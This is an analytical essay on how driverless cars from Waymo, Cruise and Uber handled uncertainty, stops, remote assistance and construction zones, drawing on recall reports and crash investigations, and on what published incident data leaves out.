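On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on (Fortune, 2025). Some blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service citywide until Sunday evening.

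Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and may request a "confirmation check" before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

This explanation fits what people saw in the streets, because a car waiting for an answer would stand still at the intersection. It is also an admission against Waymo's interest. The company had first stressed the scale of the power cut, but here it attributed part of the problem to a procedure it had introduced when its fleet was much smaller. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of helpers on duty or the length of the delays. Outsiders have only its general account of why the cars stopped, and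 no record of what any individual car had estimated.

The figure of 7,000 crossings is also hard to interpret, because Waymo did not report how many of them required an answer first or how many cars got stuck. If one attempt in 100 had led to a long wait, about 70 cars would have blocked an intersection.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose that 300 cars share 20 helpers, and that each answer takes 30 seconds. The helpers can then give at most 40 answers a minute. (All these values are invented, and the calculation ignores random variation.)

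| Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Wait before a helper is free | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | None | 5 |
| 6 minutes | 40 | 1 minute | 60 |
| 3 minutes | 40 | 4 minutes | 180 |

In the last row, more than half the fleet is standing still at any moment, although every car is correctly following a cautious rule. Doubling the time between requests cuts the number of stationary cars by two thirds. Waymo's remedy could therefore make a large difference. The company now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". But fewer checks also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

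Adding helpers would work too, but a rare emergency requires far more of them than a normal day. Cars in one fleet run the same software and depend on the same staff, so an event that confuses one will probably confuse many. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require proof that fleets could cope with an earthquake.

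California has since adopted regulations that let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that autonomous vehicles may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. Any vehicle already inside must leave. The regulations also set new standards for remote staff. However, vehicles cannot follow an order to leave if they are waiting for an answer before they can move.

### Waiting through green lights

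Driverless cars can also get stuck when there is no power cut. In a video posted on 20 May 2026, two Waymo cars stayed at a traffic light through ten green phases before the woman waiting behind them called the emergency services. Wilson (2026), in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, puts the whole wait at 50 minutes.

The video shows what the cars did but not why. They may have been waiting for a remote answer, lost their radio connection or developed a fault, all of which would look the same from behind. The second car may simply have been stuck behind the first. The case shows that a stall can last long enough for somebody else to call the police, but it is not evidence that the software was unsure.

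When a driverless car is unsure how to proceed, stopping is often safer for its passengers than continuing. Stopping mostly harms other people, such as drivers who swerve around the car or an ambulance crew that cannot get through. A developer that counts only collisions involving its own cars would miss most of this harm.

### Leaving a minimal risk stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre ends with the vehicle at a standstill. The rules describe the manoeuvre in some detail but contain much less about what happens next. Under the EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle may move off again only after its self-checks, a remote operator or both have confirmed that the reason for the stop is gone. A stricter international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human involvement. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specifications for the return to traffic in either the regulations or the main safety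 standards.

One list gives nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned driverless car might have to stop. Some are faults, such as a power failure or a broken sensor. In others, the car has reached the edge of its operational design domain, or something has happened that its designers did not consider. The reason determines what has to change before the car can leave. A car that stopped for heavy rain can continue when the rain eases, but one with a failed power supply may be unable to continue safely at all.

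The remote operator has to find out why the car stopped, check whether the cause has gone and then choose whether to let the car rejoin traffic, have it drive slowly to a safer place or leave it where it is. The operator relies mainly on information from the car, which may have stopped because its sensors or software were unreliable.

A car stopped in a live motorway lane is in danger from the traffic behind. But if it drives slowly to the shoulder, the connection could drop halfway or the fault could make it swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have got used to the car being stationary may also not expect it to move.

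One way to compare the options is to ask how long help would take. If *r* is the risk of a crash per minute while the car stands still, *T* is the time until help arrives and *m* is the risk of a crash during the move, moving is safer when

*m* < *rT*

Suppose that moving to the shoulder has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a crash, and that standing in the lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute. Moving is then safer if help will take more than 5 minutes to arrive. If the car is already on a shoulder, where the risk is 1 in 200,000 per minute, moving elsewhere at the same 1 in 2,000 risk is safer only if help will take more than 100 minutes. These figures are invented, and a real operator would have no reliable numbers for the risk of moving or the risk per minute of staying put.

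Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts, drawing a tree of yes-or-no questions for each reason. The trees help show how complicated the decision is, but they contain no probabilities, so they cannot show how often an operator would have no acceptable option. The researchers suggest that a car should perhaps not drive automatically on a stretch of road where stopping would leave it in an unacceptable position. They add that several robotaxis may need the same piece of shoulder, a problem that a private car does not have.

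### The Cruise crash of 2023

Moving again after a stop can be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles per hour.

Cruise's lawyers commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to examine the vehicle's data. Exponent found that the software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, but not when somebody may be under the car. A camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not correctly classify or track them.

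In this case, investigators could establish what the system had estimated because they had its internal data. The software reached a definite but wrong interpretation of the impact and acted on it. A rule to request help when unsure would not have prevented the dragging unless the software had also treated a recent collision, by itself, as a reason for uncertainty. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

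### The Uber crash of 2018

Information from five seconds earlier could have prevented another crash, had the software kept it. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel but was not watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had estimated:

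| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
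| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough, and her successive positions showed that she was moving across the road. But software needs at least two positions of the same object to calculate its speed and direction. Each time Uber's software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. This left it with a single position, from which it could not tell that she was crossing. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

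The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, because software that labels an object a vehicle, then something else, then a bicycle within three seconds has not identified it. A more cautious design could have slowed the car for any unidentified object near its path and kept the record of the object's movement when its label changed.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and a one-second pause then delayed its response further. Uber had programmed the pause to avoid braking for false alarms, and during it the system would check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. After the pause, the software calculated that even its hardest permitted braking could not prevent a crash. In that case, it was designed to slow the car only gradually and sound an alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact.

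At about 44 miles per hour (19.6 m/s), a vehicle braking at 7 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, it was therefore slightly too late to stop. But if the brakes had worked without delay, braking this hard immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour, instead of the actual 39.

The NTSB's unusually complete record shows each classification and prediction, so a reader can follow how the information was present and then disappeared. There is much less evidence on more recent robotaxi incidents.

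### Slowing without stopping, and stopping without waiting

In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The manufacturer writes the description of the defect, so Waymo's reports contain its own account of its software.

Sometimes the software recognised a danger but did too little about it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, then slow down without stopping. The description shows that the system had judged the lane "potentially untraversable", but does not give a probability or the level at which the car should have stopped. NHTSA records that, as an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. In effect, the company narrowed the operational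 design domain so that its cars would face the decision less often.

In other incidents, the software responded correctly at first but let the car proceed too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights but, in certain circumstances, drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule against blocking others may have contributed.

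The stop shows that the software detected a reason to wait, but not why it later disregarded that reason. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed, because most of the violations under investigation came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

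### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones continued in 2026 despite several corrections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first two groups of incidents in the table. The later counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which summarises the November recall.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
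|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs | Freeway restrictions until Waymo improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | A freeway pause, then new software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | A software update on 6 November |
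| 9 November | Three more incidents | A California ban on 11 November, then a nationwide pause |

The first recall report, which covered 3,871 vehicles, attributes the defect to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software did not recognise the zone, it never registered any uncertainty, but if it recognised the zone and gave more weight to another hazard, it had the right information and overrode it. Because the report joins the two reasons with "and/or", readers cannot tell which applied to any of the seven cars in May.

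Waymo's remedy was to improve the recognition of construction zones and prioritise them over other hazards. The new software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in such a zone. Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that have already entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways. Its spokesperson called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway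 Operations*, that the latest incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May.

The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. A software update on 6 November was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. According to the recall filing, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones on 9 November. These incidents are presumably separate from the one the DMV cited, since they came after the update.

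The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to get past a police traffic break and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold the traffic back. A video clearly shows the incident, but nobody has published how the software classified the police cars. It might have classified them as slow vehicles to overtake, or as police without recognising the traffic break. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected a possible construction zone, which it may not do on an open freeway.

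Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every market where it had done so, and on 19 November it filed two recalls. The recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Staying off freeways avoids the problem, but at the end of November the company was still working on a permanent remedy. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof before it lifts the ban that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

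### When the officer disappears from view

The other November recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer. The company had already completed a software update on 6 November.

As in Tempe, the right action depends on something the sensors detected earlier. If an officer signals a driver to wait and a bus then passes between them, the driver keeps waiting. Software that uses only the current scene might go back to obeying the traffic light. But it cannot store the signal indefinitely, since the officer may have left while the bus was in the way. A sensible compromise would be to retain the instruction for some time, approach slowly and then request remote help.

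The public description covers the car's behaviour but not its software's estimates. The software may have treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction, or it may have been uncertain and continued anyway. Determining which happened would require the car's internal data.

### What incident reports leave out

The published reports cover eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, but they don't show, even roughly, how many closed lanes Waymo's cars came across in that period, so a failure rate can't be calculated. If the cars came across 1,000, they entered about 1 in 90, which would be alarming, but if they came across 100,000, they entered about 1 in 9,000, which might compare well with human drivers.

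Mileage is only a partial substitute. The California State Assembly reports more than 9 million test miles in the state between December 2024 and November 2025, of which 4.192 million were driverless. These totals do not show how many miles were on freeways or passed a closed lane. A company could halve its incidents per mile by driving more on quiet roads, without improving its software.

The size of a recall doesn't show how often the vehicles fail. In its first construction-zone report, Waymo put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent because all 3,871 ran the same software, but only a few of them had driven into a construction zone.

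The absence of collisions in 11 incursions is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If each incursion has the same independent chance *p* of a collision, the chance of no collisions is (1 − *p*)¹¹, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 24 per cent. This record is therefore compatible with a collision risk anywhere from almost zero to about one in four per incursion.

The count of incidents may be incomplete. A car that enters an empty construction zone at night may go unnoticed, while one filmed trying to pass the police becomes national news. Unnecessary stops are even harder to count, because a car that waits 20 seconds for no good reason causes no damage and seldom prompts a complaint. Bad publicity can also increase reporting even if the cars behave no differently.

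Stanford CIS responded to the power cut and several other incidents by calling on Waymo to disclose much more. For closed lanes, useful disclosure would include the number of closures the cars encountered, how many the software recognised and how often it requested help. For remote assistance, it would include the number of requests per 1,000 miles, the median wait, the longest waits and the share of answers that were wrong. Companies could publish all this without revealing how their software works. California's new regulations require broader data reporting, but a regulator can calculate a failure rate only if companies also report the occasions when nothing went wrong.
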